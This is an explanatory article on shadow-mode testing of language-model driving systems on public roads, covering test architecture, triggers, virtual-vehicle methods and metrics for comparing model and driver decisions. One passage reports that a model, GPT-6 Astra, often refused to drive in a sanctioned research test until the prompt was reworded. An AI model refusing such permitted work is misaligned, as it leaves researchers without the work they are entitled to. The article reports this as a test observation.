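# Shadow-mode testing of language-model driving systems on real roads

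## What is shadow mode, and what is being tested?

Shadow mode, also called silent testing, is a way of testing a driving system on public roads without letting it drive. The system runs on a computer in the car, takes in live data from the cameras and other sensors, and works out what it would do next, while a person or other software drives.

In a shadow-mode test, a driver might be going down a city street at 40 km/h when a cyclist pulls out from behind a parked van. The driver brakes, but at that instant a language model processing the car's camera images logs "continue at 40 km/h". The log isn't connected to the brakes, so the car still slows down and the model doesn't put the cyclist at risk. The engineers then have a record of the model's decision to review.

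A system in shadow mode has no control authority, meaning that its output cannot move the steering, throttle or brakes. Some test vehicles enforce this in hardware. The research car in *EDGAR* (2023) has a measurement mode in which the electronics disconnect the driving software from every actuator but leave the car's sensors and computers running. In a separate autonomous mode, the same software steers the car on public roads while a safety driver watches the system and takes over when needed. Tesla announced shadow mode for its customers' cars in 2016 and later told California's Department of Motor Vehicles, in a letter published by Electrek, that the features run in the background "without actuating any vehicle controls whatsoever".

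*Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*, Wang's 2021 doctoral thesis from Darmstadt, gives a more formal account. A virtual vehicle drives in a virtual world alongside the real car, using real sensor input but with no link to the real actuators. The virtual vehicle and the real car's driver, which may be a human or an automated system, make their decisions simultaneously and independently. Readers of test results need to know who or what was driving, because the same model produces different kinds of evidence when a human drives the car, when other software does, and when the model itself does. The test need not cover a complete driving system. Wang's project page, *Verification and validation*, describes a silent test of only a lane-marking detector.

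A disagreement is a moment when the shadow system's decision differs from the human driver's by more than a threshold the testers have set. If the threshold is a difference of 10 km/h in speed two seconds ahead, it is a disagreement when the driver slows to 15 km/h while the model holds 40, but not when the driver slows only to 35. Automotive Testing Technology International quotes an earlier Tesla letter that lists this comparison with "how drivers actually drive" as one use of the data. A disagreement does not necessarily mean the model made an error, since people also brake for no good reason.

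Shadow mode is an open-loop test: the system's outputs do not affect the inputs it receives next. Suppose the model logs "continue at 40 km/h" while the driver brakes for a cyclist. The next camera images still show a slowing car and a cyclist at a safe distance. In a closed-loop test, the outputs move a real or simulated vehicle, so the same output would lead to images with the cyclist much closer. Shadow-mode results can therefore overstate or understate how well the model would drive.

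### Language models and the rest of the driving system

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text that produces text, including reasons and decisions. A vision-language model (VLM) also takes images or video as input. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM that developers have trained further to output driving actions or a path. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field, write the general form as

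a = H(F(x))

where x is everything that goes in (camera images, perhaps laser-scanner data, the car's own speed, an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection"), F is the VLM, and H is the component that turns the VLM's internal representation into an action a.

The action is often a trajectory, a path with a time attached to each point. If the points are half a second apart, a car travelling at a steady 40 km/h covers about 5.6 metres between them. When the car brakes, the points get closer together. Two trajectories can therefore follow the same line on the map even though only one of them has the car stop for a cyclist. The planner is the part of a driving system that chooses the path and speed for the next few seconds. In a conventional system, it is separate software that uses the output of the parts that detect objects and predict their movements. A language model may replace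 the planner, advise it, or have nothing to do with it once the car is moving.

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to drive, for example dry city streets below 50 km/h. The US road-safety regulator NHTSA, in its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), defines an automated driving system as hardware and software that can together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis, whether or not the system is limited to a particular domain. Driver assistance may steer and brake, but a human remains responsible for watching the road. Automated driving begins at Level 3 in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the source of the familiar numbered levels.

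A shadow system fits awkwardly into these levels. The ISO edition of the same document, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, assigns the level according to the features engaged at the time, and a shadow system is never engaged. A car running software for fully driverless operation in shadow mode is therefore an ordinary car while a human drives it. The intended use still affects how to read the log, because an attentive human might notice a cyclist that a driver-assistance model missed, but nobody would be watching for the mistakes of a model meant to drive alone.

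### Where the language model sits

In the most direct arrangement, the language model outputs the path itself. Hu and colleagues explain that some models of this kind write the coordinates as text, while others have an added numerical component that produces coordinates or values for steering, throttle and brake. In a shadow test, the testers measure the gap between the model's trajectory and the one the human drove. They can also measure how long the model takes to answer, provided it runs on the computer and network connection it would use in service. If the model correctly decides to brake for the cyclist but takes two seconds to answer, the car will have travelled 22 metres by then.

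That delay has been the usual objection to putting a language model in this position. *Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving (LLM4AD)* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reported that LLMs typically needed seconds to process text. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested four general-purpose models with full control of a car instead of in shadow mode. They directly controlled a Toyota Corolla's steering and speed on a 127-metre cone course in a parking lot, at no more than 3.5 metres a second and with a safety driver. GPT-6 Astra finished on its second attempt, 4 minutes and 44 seconds after its first command. No other model got past the halfway point. The car kept moving while the models computed, and in one development run it travelled 2.4 metres before the next plan was ready. In shadow mode, the same delay would be logged but would not affect the car.

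A language model can instead advise a faster planner, as it does at Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that fuses camera, laser and radar data for quick reactions, and a slower VLM that helps interpret unusual scenes. In the company's example, a vehicle is burning ahead, and the VLM can supply a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route, even though the lanes may be physically clear. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls these signals "hints" and explains that the company limits the VLM to them because a VLM is too slow for real-time control and, by itself, too poor at judging where things are in space. Cui and colleagues' earlier design also fits this arrangement, although their LLM had more influence over the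 driving. It received a written description of the scene ("A vehicle is located 50 meters ahead of your current position") and wrote short programs, which the rest of the driving system executed.

Advice such as "slow down" is harder to test in shadow mode than a path, because there may be no trajectory to compare with the human driver's. Testers can check whether the driver slowed down soon afterwards, or they can run the planner on the same data with and without the advice and see whether its trajectory changes. The two methods can give quite different results for the same model. Waymo's cars have a separate validation layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. In a system like that, a score for the VLM alone will count mistakes that would never have affected the car's driving, and a score for the whole system will hide them.

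In the remaining case, the language model does not choose the car's movements and only shapes training or monitors another system. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), a large VLM helps to compute the rewards from which a small driving network learns in simulation. After training, the developers discard the reward apparatus, and only the small network goes into the car. *Orion-Lite* (2026) replaces the LLM in an existing driving model through distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce what a large one does, and reports that the reasoning component then runs 150 times faster. The motive is again speed. *Distill to Think, Foresee to Act* (2026) contrasts the seconds that end-to-end VLAs need with the milliseconds that its own distilled network needs. A shadow test of such a car examines the small network. It may be a good test, but a developer would be wrong to advertise it as a test of a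 language model.

A monitoring model, by contrast, can itself run in shadow mode, and one of the few published shadow tests involving language models is of this type. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) had a simulation-trained network, rather than a human or a language model, drive a Ford van in Madison, Wisconsin, with a speed cap of 15 km/h and a safety driver. Alongside the network, they ran the reward system from its training, including the VLM, on live sensor data with no effect on the controls. This let them check whether the reward system's estimate of danger followed the scene, and in the episodes they show, it did. The reward stayed positive behind an ordinary lead vehicle, dipped at a parked car with traffic cones, and turned sharply negative when a pedestrian stepped into a crosswalk.

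The evidence is thin, coming from one vehicle on one day and a handful of illustrated episodes. The small network did the braking, and the VLM's signal had no path to the controls. Huang and colleagues nonetheless write in places as though the signal had caused the van to brake or go around the obstacle. The signal did coincide with the braking, which is an encouraging sign about the training.

### Two tests that are easy to confuse with it

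The word "shadow" has also had nearly the opposite meaning. In *End Public 'Shadow' Driving!*, an SAE magazine article, DeKort (2019) used it for road tests in which a safety driver lets go of the wheel, gives the system full control and watches. DeKort objected that people nearby depend on the safety driver reacting in time. That objection doesn't apply to a system whose output goes only to a log, so the relevance of older criticism of "shadow driving" depends on whether the human or the system was driving.

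Shadow testing also resembles data replay, in which engineers record a drive and later feed the data to the system in a laboratory. The dissertation *A contribution to virtual calibration and validation methods for driver assistance systems* lists the two as separate methods, but both are open-loop. Waymo compares replay to "stepping into a video replay", where the traffic doesn't react to what the system does, and this describes a shadow test almost as well. The difference is that a shadow test is live, so the system has to handle whatever happens on the road, at the pace it happens, on the equipment in the car. In a laboratory, engineers can pause the recording, rerun it with a later version of the model, or choose only the interesting minutes.

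Huang and colleagues also ran a replay test, and their results show that open-loop output must be read cautiously. On recorded frames of the stop sign and pedestrian, their driving network's desired speed fell from 32.4 km/h to 30.0 km/h when the hazard detector fired. Taken literally, this means the van would continue toward the pedestrian at 30 km/h. But when the same network drove the van under its speed cap, it completed 15 of 20 trials in that scenario, with the safety driver stepping in four times. Huang and colleagues present the replay as a check that the network responds to hazards at all, not as a measure of how well it drives, which seems right.

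### Finding faults and showing safety

People run shadow tests to answer two questions, though they often state only one. The first is where the model goes wrong. Wang, Storms and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles*, use silent testing to find dangerous situations that nobody had thought to list. ("SOTIF" is the engineering term for safety problems that arise without anything being broken.) Even a single good example is useful for this question. The log entry about the cyclist, with the images and the model's stated reason, may be enough for an engineer to find and fix a fault. The saved moments don't have to be representative of ordinary driving, and it is better to select for situations where the model is likely to go wrong.

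The second question is whether the model is safe enough to drive. A single example is little evidence on this question, unless it is bad enough to rule the model out. The answer depends on how often dangerous errors occur across the whole operational design domain, how severe their results would be, and what rate whoever has the authority to decide will accept. The sample must include uneventful miles in the proportion in which they occur in that domain. It must also be very large. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* (2026) estimates that traditional testing would take decades, or hundreds of millions of miles, to cover the full range of situations a vehicle may meet.

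More shadow miles would not supply all of this evidence, because a shadow log records the model's choices but not what they would have led to. Waymo argues that no amount of simulation, manual driving or driving with a test driver can replicate what a system meets when it is fully in charge. The company has an interest in saying this, since it has more driverless miles than almost anyone, but it is hard to disagree on the narrow point about outcomes. The log shows that the model would have continued at 40 km/h. Because the driver braked, the log can't show whether the car would have hit the cyclist or the model would have corrected itself half a second later, when the bicycle was larger in the frame.

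## How is a shadow test built, step by step?

A shadow log contains only what the engineers arranged to record. They have to copy the sensor data without disturbing the car, match each of the model's answers to the moment it refers to, and decide which few seconds to save from hours of driving. The hardest part of the design is deciding what input to give the model after its answer differs from what the driver did.

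One of the most fully described shadow tests used a tram in Darmstadt. *Silent Testing der Fahrzeugsteuerung zur Identifikation von Herausforderungen und Möglichkeiten* (Ruppert, 2024), a German doctoral thesis, describes how the tram stayed in ordinary passenger service, with its usual drivers, while extra sensors recorded the streets. The software under test was conventional and a tram doesn't steer, but a car with a language model needs much the same equipment.

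### From the sensors to the log

The tram carried two radars, two laser scanners, five cameras and a satellite positioning receiver. An interface to the vehicle also gave Ruppert the tram's speed and the driver's control inputs. The inputs are worth recording separately from speed because a vehicle starts to slow only some time after the driver reaches for the brake, and it can also slow when nobody is braking.

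The shadow computer should work on a copy of the sensor data. If it shares a processor or data link with equipment that the car relies on, a demanding model can slow that equipment down and affect the driving. If the team shrinks the camera images in the copy to save bandwidth, it tests the model on less detail than the model would have in service.

Every image, laser scan and pedal reading needs a time stamp from the same clock. A car at 40 km/h covers 1.1 metres in a tenth of a second, and if the clocks differ by that much, the model can appear to brake later than the driver when both braked at the same instant. For a language model, engineers need to know both when the camera took the image and when the answer arrived. Ramabadran and colleagues, whose models drove a real car around a cone course, learned this during development. Their software at first rejected some paths that arrived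 late, and then shifted such paths to the car's current position. The shift stopped the rejections but hid the delay. The final version attaches a time stamp and the age of the image to every response. A shadow test needs the same information, because the corrected paths alone would not reveal that a model was slow.

The team then isolates the shadow system from the actuators. The research car EDGAR does this in hardware. A software setting alone can also do it, but this is weaker protection. For example, the aftermarket device in Ramabadran and colleagues' Corolla plugs into the car's internal network and can send steering, acceleration and braking commands over it. A team could run a shadow test on such a device by never sending a command, but a single wrong setting would then let the model control the car. A read-only connection removes that risk. Either way, the team can check the isolation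 on private ground before the first public drive by having the shadow system command full braking and confirming that the car doesn't respond.

The model now has to keep up with the incoming images. The small network that drove Huang and colleagues' van made 20 decisions a second, which is faster than many language models can manage. If a new image arrives before the model has answered the last one, the software can queue the new image or drop it. Queuing is the wrong choice for driving because the answers fall further and further behind the current scene. Dropping images leaves gaps in the log but keeps the answers current.

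The log should include the model's raw output, any path that software computed from it, the driver's inputs, the path the car took, and who or what was driving. Positioning accuracy limits how finely the two paths can be compared. The satellite receiver in the Corolla reported a median accuracy of 0.9 metres, so a half-metre gap between the model's path and the driver's could be measurement error.

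Ruppert followed this sequence except that the tram recorded its sensor data and the automation software processed them afterwards on the university's high-performance computer. Ruppert calls this an offline shadow system and says it was used because the new software would need changes, and a live test can't repeat a drive with the corrected version. Strictly speaking, it is data replay on recordings from ordinary service, so it couldn't test whether the software was fast enough to run in the tram.

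### Ring buffers and triggers

Recording everything produces a lot of data. Each of the tram's five cameras delivers images of 2056 by 1542 pixels. At three bytes a pixel and, say, ten images a second, the five together produce about 1.7 terabytes an hour before compression. Compression cuts this a great deal, but a large fleet still can't upload everything. *Flyer Runtime Scenario Identification*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, gives limited storage and bandwidth as the reason for filtering recordings.

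Shadow tests usually record to a ring buffer, a block of memory of fixed size in which the newest data overwrite the oldest. It holds perhaps the last 30 seconds of the drive. A trigger is a rule for choosing which moments to save. When it fires, the software copies the buffer to permanent storage and keeps recording a little longer. If the buffer is too short, the saved clip starts after the cause of the problem. For example, a five-second clip might show a cyclist coming out from behind a parked van but leave out the moment eight seconds earlier when the bicycle was in plain view and the model should have noted it.

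If the trigger compares paths and the model plans three seconds ahead, the software also has to wait those three seconds to see whether the driver took the same path. The buffer therefore has to be longer than the planning horizon and the model's response time combined. If engineers copy the buffer length from a conventional system, they may lose the image that a slow model was responding to.

Ruppert's trigger compares accelerations and fires when

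|a_shadow − a_driver| > 2.0 m/s²

where a_shadow is the acceleration that the automation asks for and a_driver is the one the human produces. The threshold comes from a look at how much drivers vary on an easy task. Ruppert took 268 recorded approaches to one tram stop, on a straight stretch of separate track with nothing in the way, and kept the 85 in which the tram was within 3 km/h of the median speed at 150 metres from the stop. Even in these, the accelerations differed by up to about 1.5 m/s². A threshold below that would have flagged ordinary human variation, and Ruppert expected people to vary more around obstacles. The figure of 2.0 is a first proposal for trams in one city, and a team testing cars would have to take its own measurements.

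Other triggers detect unusual scenes instead of unusual decisions. Fraunhofer IESE uses autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress data and rebuild it. They rebuild familiar scenes more accurately than strange ones, so a large error suggests that the scene is new. Unlike comparing the driver's decisions with the model's, as Tesla has done, this method can catch a hazard that both missed. It can also fill the disk with recordings of unusual but harmless things, such as odd billboards.

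A comparison can also miss an error when the driver and the automation brake for different reasons. In Ruppert's example, the driver brakes for a stop signal while the automation overlooks the signal but brakes for a pedestrian crossing at the same place. The accelerations match, so no trigger fires. Ruppert thinks an exact overlap is unlikely to last, because the automation would pull away once the pedestrian had gone. Ruppert accepts missing such cases because the aim was to find problems, not to prove safety. A team that wants to prove safety should also save clips at random times, because otherwise it can't estimate how many errors its triggers miss.

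After upload, people review the clips. Ruppert's planner logged a reason for each acceleration and the positions of the objects involved, so when it braked harder than the driver, a program could sort the cases by cause. In the more dangerous case, where the driver brakes and the automation doesn't, the logged reason may only be "clear track", and someone has to watch the video to work out what the driver saw. Lost clips can also skew the sample. A car whose storage fills up in heavy traffic will drop clips from the busiest streets, where triggers fire most often.

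### Restarting from the driver's position

In the simple design, the shadow system plans a new move at every step, starting from the real car's position and speed. The software logs the plan, and the next input shows where the human has driven the car.

Suppose a car is following a truck on a motorway, both at 72 km/h, and the model logs "change to the left lane" in order to overtake. The driver stays in the lane, so the camera still shows the back of the same truck, and the model may log the same decision again, perhaps dozens of times. Its input is all real, but it never has to finish the lane change or deal with traffic in the left lane, so the log contains repeated decisions to start overtaking and none of the decisions that would follow.

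Ruppert chose this design for the tram and argues that its main drawback affects planning, since object detection works the same whoever is driving. Also, because rails fix a tram's course, the system can differ from the driver only in speed, while in a car it can differ in both speed and course.

The restart design also rules out some common measures of danger. Time to collision, for example, is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In a restart test, both values result from the human's driving. If the driver brakes early for a pedestrian the software hasn't detected, the time to collision stays long and a trigger based on it doesn't fire. This is why Ruppert compared intended accelerations instead.

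### Letting the virtual car diverge

*Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation*, or VAAFO, lets the shadow system carry out its own decisions in a virtual world. Wachenfeld and Winner proposed it in 2015. According to Ruppert, their version would have used information from later in the drive to correct earlier moments in the virtual world. If the sensors detected a pedestrian late, the software would add that pedestrian to the earlier moments, so that the late detection couldn't hide a planning mistake. Nobody tried this version in practice. In 2019 Wang and Winner dropped the correction because of the effort it took, and let the virtual car move differently from the real one.

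That freedom creates a problem with the sensor data. The real car's sensors report where objects are relative to the real car, and the virtual car is now somewhere else. Wang therefore transforms the coordinates. In the simplest case, with both cars pointing the same way, an object at position r relative to the real car lies at

r′ = r − d

relative to the virtual car, where d is the displacement between the two cars. If the virtual car is 8 metres farther on and one lane (3.5 metres) to the left, a truck 40 metres ahead of the real car is 32 metres ahead of the virtual one and 3.5 metres to its right. When the two cars point in different directions the calculation also needs a rotation, and it has to adjust relative speeds.

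The arithmetic is easy, but it only moves the other road users to the right places and can't make them react to the virtual car. In the overtaking example, suppose another car is 30 metres behind in the left lane, travelling at about 100 km/h, when the virtual car pulls out and accelerates at 1 m/s². The real car has stayed in the right lane, so the approaching driver has no reason to slow down. The table gives the gap between the approaching car and the virtual car, first with the movement the sensors record and then with the movement expected if the approaching driver had slowed gently, at 1 m/s².

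| Seconds after pulling out | Virtual car's lead over the real car | Gap, approaching car as recorded | Gap, approaching car slows gently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 30 m | 30 m |
| 2 | 2 m | 16 m | 18 m |
| 4 | 8 m | 6 m | 14 m |
| 6 | 18 m | 0 m (collision) | 18 m |

The recorded traffic reasonably approximates what would have happened for two seconds, but by six seconds it produces a crash that an attentive driver would have avoided by slowing down. Weber, Thiem and Konigorski (2021), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, identify this as a weakness of VAAFO. Even when the sensors work perfectly, the method can label a decision dangerous merely because another road user could not respond to it. Someone then has to remove such cases by hand.

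Other errors favour the model. A driver in the left lane could see past the truck, but the real car's sensors are still behind it. A stationary car beyond the truck may therefore be missing from the virtual world, and the virtual car would drive through that spot without registering a collision.

VAAFO limits this problem by giving each virtual car a short lifetime. The software creates a new virtual car at a regular interval, which Wang calls the birth cycle, and gives it the real car's current position and speed. It removes the car after a set lifetime. With a birth every second and a lifetime of four seconds, four virtual cars would be running at once, with the older ones farther from the real car. The other road users come from live sensor data throughout. A short lifetime may end before the manoeuvre does, hiding the effects of a bad decision, but a long one makes the surroundings less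 credible and allows false collisions like the one in the table.

The triggers also differ from those in a restart design. Weber and colleagues, writing before Wang had finished the thesis, describe a first filter that compares the positions of the virtual and real cars, followed by a check on whether a sensor error explains the difference. Wang's later version uses a criticality index. As Ruppert explains it, the software works out how hard each vehicle would have to accelerate or, more often, brake to stay out of trouble. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the simplest such figure is

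a = v² / 2d

with v the speed and d the distance to the obstacle. At 40 km/h and 30 metres this is 2.1 m/s², ordinary firm braking. At 10 metres it is 6.2 m/s², close to an emergency stop. One trigger fires when this demand passes a limit for the real car, and another when it does so for a virtual car. Two more watch how fast the demand changes. If the sensors overlook an obstacle until it is 10 metres away, the demand jumps from nothing to 6.2 m/s² in one step, and the jump exposes the late detection.

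The published tests show that this machinery works on a small scale. *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing* (Wang, Storms and Winner, 2022) reports two simulated cases and one real-world case in which the triggers found critical situations while the system was running. According to Ruppert, the real drive in Wang's thesis was a few minutes on a motorway. Wang made the method's coverage, the share of possible failures it can catch, one of four research questions and used simulations and road tests to determine where the method applies. A drive that short can show that virtual cars start, diverge and expire as they should, but measuring what share of dangerous decisions the triggers catch would require a large set of decisions already known to be dangerous, on many kinds of road.

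It is also unclear whether VAAFO has been used on city streets. Ruppert wrote in 2024 that nobody had applied it in a city, but Wang's project page, *Verification and validation*, mentions demonstrations in urban and highway scenarios. The page doesn't describe them in detail, and they may have been simulations, so it would be unwise to rely on them.

Some researchers have tried to simulate how other road users would react. Ruppert describes a design by Koenig and colleagues in which a neural network generates the behaviour of the surrounding vehicles, guided by what the real vehicles did. Weber and colleagues propose replaying recorded traffic, such as drone footage, until the system under test departs from the original driver's behaviour by more than a threshold. Simulated agents would then control the other road users. Either design would let the approaching car in the table slow down.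 However, the result is only as good as the model of how people drive, and Ruppert considered such a model impractical for city streets, where cyclists and pedestrians behave in too many ways.

### Fitting a language model into the chain

VAAFO could work with a language model that reads a written description of the scene, because its coordinate transformation works on a list of objects. The same transformation can't shift a VLM's camera images 8 metres forward and one lane to the left. Software would have to generate the new view, and any flaw in it could influence the model's answer. The restart design is therefore the realistic choice for a VLM on live images, despite its limits.

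Whichever design they use, the testers have to keep the same version of everything that affects the model's answers throughout the test. Ramabadran and colleagues list both the models and the versions of the agent software that ran them, because that software adds its own instructions. They also give the setting for how much the models reason before acting. If a model runs on a remote server, its maker may update it without changing its name, and a log that spans the update would mix answers from two systems.

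The prompt matters as much as the model. *CARE Drive* (2026) put VLMs in an overtaking situation where experts recommended breaking a strict rule. Without further guidance, the models kept to the rule. When the researchers added human reasons to the prompt, overtaking appeared, at rates that varied a good deal with the model and the reasoning strategy. A shadow test of one prompt is therefore weak evidence about another. Ramabadran and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra often refused to drive at all until they reworded the prompt. Refusals should be logged as results rather than as missing data. A shadow test should also use the prompt the model would get in service, because telling the model that it isn't really driving could change its answers.

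Language models can also give different answers to identical input. The model assigns a score z to each possible next piece of text, and software picks one at random with probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is a setting called temperature. If "brake" scores 2 and "continue" scores 1, with no other options, the model brakes 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99% of the time at 0.2. A single logged "continue" could thus be the model's settled choice or a one-in-a-hundred accident. Testers who have recorded the temperature and the other sampling settings can rerun the saved clip many times to find out which.

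Many driving prompts include recent actions, so the testers also need a rule for whose actions to list in a shadow test, where a human is driving. If the prompt lists the model's own decisions, the text can contradict the images, as when the model decided to brake but the car kept going. Listing the human's actions at least keeps the text consistent with the images, but it gives the model continual examples of good driving that it wouldn't have when in control. The testers should report which they chose.

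The next step is to convert the model's answer into a path that software can compare with the driver's. Ramabadran and colleagues first asked for paths as points in metres, pixels in the image or chains of curves, but the models estimated absolute distances too poorly to use these formats well. They settled on a steering percentage, a speed and a duration. Geometry converts such a command into a path. For example, a car with 2.7 metres between its axles and its front wheels turned by 5 degrees follows a circle with a radius of about 31 metres. But the format worked partly because the models could compare the steering they had requested with the steering the car reported, and adjust. In shadow mode the car reports the human's steering, so the model can't adjust this way and may do worse with this format than it would if it were driving.

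Finally, the model can run in the car or on a remote server. A computer in the car has limited power and cooling, which favours small models. A remote server can run the largest ones, but every image has to cross a mobile network (Ramabadran and colleagues used a phone hotspot). Some answers will be lost in tunnels and on remote roads, so the log will under-represent those places. Querying a large model can also be expensive. GPT-6 Astra's two attempts at the 127-metre course cost $9.75 at list prices, or about $50 per kilometre of progress. The car was crawling, and the cost per kilometre would be far lower at normal speeds, but cost is still a reason to query a large remote model only when a cheaper trigger has fired. The team then gets no answers for the uneventful driving in between.

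### Residual risks and the privacy of recordings

In a shadow test, the model's decisions add no risk, but the equipment, the driver and the data may. Wang describes silent testing as adding no risk, and Ruppert makes the same case for a tram under human control, but both are right only about the model's decisions.

A fault in the isolation is the least likely of the remaining problems but potentially the worst, because the driver has no reason to expect the car to act by itself. The added hardware can also cause harm even if the software works correctly. When Ruppert's team chose where to mount the sensors, it had to consider how the sensors might injure a pedestrian in a collision.

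Ramabadran and colleagues built an operator's screen that shows the camera views and each of the model's commands in real time. In a shadow test, putting such a screen in front of the driver would tempt them to look away from the road. The driver might also start to follow the model's advice, in which case the test would no longer compare two independent decisions. An engineer in a passenger seat, or someone reading the log after the drive, can use the same information without either problem.

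Street video records the faces, licence plates and front doors of people who never agreed to take part, and the time stamps and positions that make the log useful also show where they were and when. Ramabadran and colleagues blurred their videos before publishing them. Blurring the images before the model sees them would protect privacy better but could spoil the test, because a pedestrian's face can show whether that person has noticed the car. The usual compromise would be to let the model process the original images and blur only the stored copies, but the team then couldn't rerun the model on exactly what it saw. The privacy risk is greater if the model runs remotely, because the unblurred images leave the car and may pass through another company's servers.

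Blurring the video still leaves some personal information in the log, because the model's written reasons can describe people ("an elderly man with a cane is waiting at the kerb"). The pedal and steering records also show in detail how one person drives. If that person drives professionally, like the drivers on the Darmstadt tram, an employer could use the data to judge their performance. Triggers and ring buffers reduce these risks, because a clip that the software overwrites after 30 seconds can't leak, but the clips they keep tend to show people at their worst moments.

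## How is a disagreement with the human driver judged?

A saved clip shows that the model and the driver chose differently, but not which of them chose badly. Testers usually start with measures that software can calculate for every moment of the drive. A person or an automated system then has to decide whose choice was right.

### Measuring the difference

For a model that outputs a path, the usual measure is displacement error, the distance between where the model planned to be and where the driver actually was. If pᵢ is the model's planned position at the i-th point in time, qᵢ is the driver's position at that time and there are N points, the average and final displacement errors are

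ADE = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖pᵢ − qᵢ‖

FDE = ‖p_N − q_N‖

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h when its driver starts braking at 3 m/s² for a cyclist, while the model plans to continue at the same speed. After one, two and three seconds, the model's planned position is 1.5, 6 and 13.5 metres ahead of the driver's. The average displacement error (ADE) is therefore 7 metres, and the final displacement error (FDE) is 13.5 metres. Both errors would be the same if the driver had continued and the model had planned to brake, although failing to brake could kill the cyclist, while braking needlessly would mostly inconvenience the driver behind. A planned path one metre to the side of the driver's has an ADE of only one metre, even if that shift would make the car hit the bicycle.

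Testers can compare manoeuvres instead of paths. In *DriveAction*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2025) built test questions from 2,610 scenes recorded by test users of the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. They reduced each driver's action to a label such as "change lane left" or "decelerate". They argue that labels suit large models because these models make decisions less often than a conventional planner outputs path points. Agreement is the share of compared moments at which the labels match.

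Simple agreement flatters a model that always gives the commonest answer. If the driver keeps to the lane at 90 moments out of 100 and changes lane at the other ten, a model that always answers "keep lane" agrees 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. In this example both are 0.9, so kappa is zero. Testers also need to decide how far apart in time two lane changes can be and still match. A model that moves over two seconds after the driver has usually made the same decision.

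For braking, testers can count misses, when the driver braked and the model didn't, and false alarms, when only the model braked. Suppose the driver brakes at 500 of 10,000 moments, and the model brakes at 450 of these and at 190 of the other 9,500. Its miss rate is 50/500, or 10%, and its false-alarm rate is 190/9,500, or 2%. Even at that 2% rate, 190 of the model's 640 braking decisions, about 30%, were false alarms, which passengers would notice if the model were driving.

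Time to collision measures danger rather than difference. For another road user at a distance d ahead, it is

TTC = d / (v_car − v_other)

If a cyclist is 25 metres ahead and riding away at 15 km/h, a car holding 40 km/h has a time to collision of 3.6 seconds. At 20 km/h and the same distance, the time is 18 seconds. In a shadow test, the car's speed in this calculation has to be the speed the model planned, not the car's real speed. Time to collision is also hard to apply to some hazards. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which presents a Waymo dataset of rare driving situations, gives the example of a flock of birds, which has no clear edge to measure to.

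Finally, software can check the planned path against rules. If 30 of 10,000 planned paths cross a solid line, the violation rate is 0.3%. Many researchers combine several checks into one score. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, examine the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), which comes from a widely used benchmark called NAVSIM:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

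NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable road. EP measures progress along the route, TTC is a score for keeping an adequate time to collision, and C measures comfort. A path that passes every check but makes only 80% of the possible progress scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.92. If the path leaves the road, DAC is zero, which makes the whole score zero.

The judgement depends heavily on which rules are scored, and this formula gives no weight to driving on the wrong side of the road. Zhu and colleagues made 42 pairs of paths that matched on the scored properties, but one path in each pair travelled an average of 8.8 metres against traffic. The average difference in score was 0.00002. A later version of the score includes direction, but a team could not have detected wrong-way driving from the original.

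### The human as answer key

Displacement error, agreement on manoeuvres, and braking misses and false alarms all treat the driver's action as the correct answer, though there are often several. For example, a good driver behind a slow cyclist might wait or might overtake with a wide gap. If the human driver overtakes and the model would have waited, the displacement error is large even though neither choice was wrong.

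Drivers also make mistakes. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, a study from the chipmaker NVIDIA, searched a large collection of human driving for segments that scored badly on rule-based measures and asked annotators whether the driving was reasonable in context. The annotators labelled 33,577 two-second windows and judged 15.3% to be driving failures. In the other 85% or so, they thought the driver had behaved reasonably despite the low scores, for example by moving out of the lane to get around an obstacle. Because the researchers selected low-scoring segments, 15.3% isn't the error rate of ordinary driving.

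To remove bad driving, Hao and colleagues had reviewers exclude mistaken pedal presses, sudden stops with nothing in the way and illegal manoeuvres such as crossing solid lines. A shadow-test team could do the same, but its reviewers should work without seeing the model's output. If they look for driver errors only where the model disagreed, they will exclude many of its mismatches but still count the cases where it matched a driver's error as successes.

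Once reviewers accept that either party can be wrong, every decision falls into one of four cases:

| | Model's decision acceptable | Model's decision unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver's decision acceptable** | Usually no clip. A clip if they chose clearly different acceptable actions. | A clip if the difference exceeds the threshold. This is the fault most shadow tests look for. |
| **Driver's decision unsafe** | A clip if the difference exceeds the threshold. A simple agreement score counts it against the model. | A clip only if they made different mistakes. No clip if they made the same one. |

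A disagreement trigger never saves the moments when the driver and the model make the same mistake. If both roll through a stop sign at walking pace, every difference measure is close to zero. Shared mistakes may be common for a model trained on human driving, since it will have learned people's bad habits along with their skills. The trigger also misses a model error that differs only slightly from a good decision, such as passing a cyclist half a metre too close.

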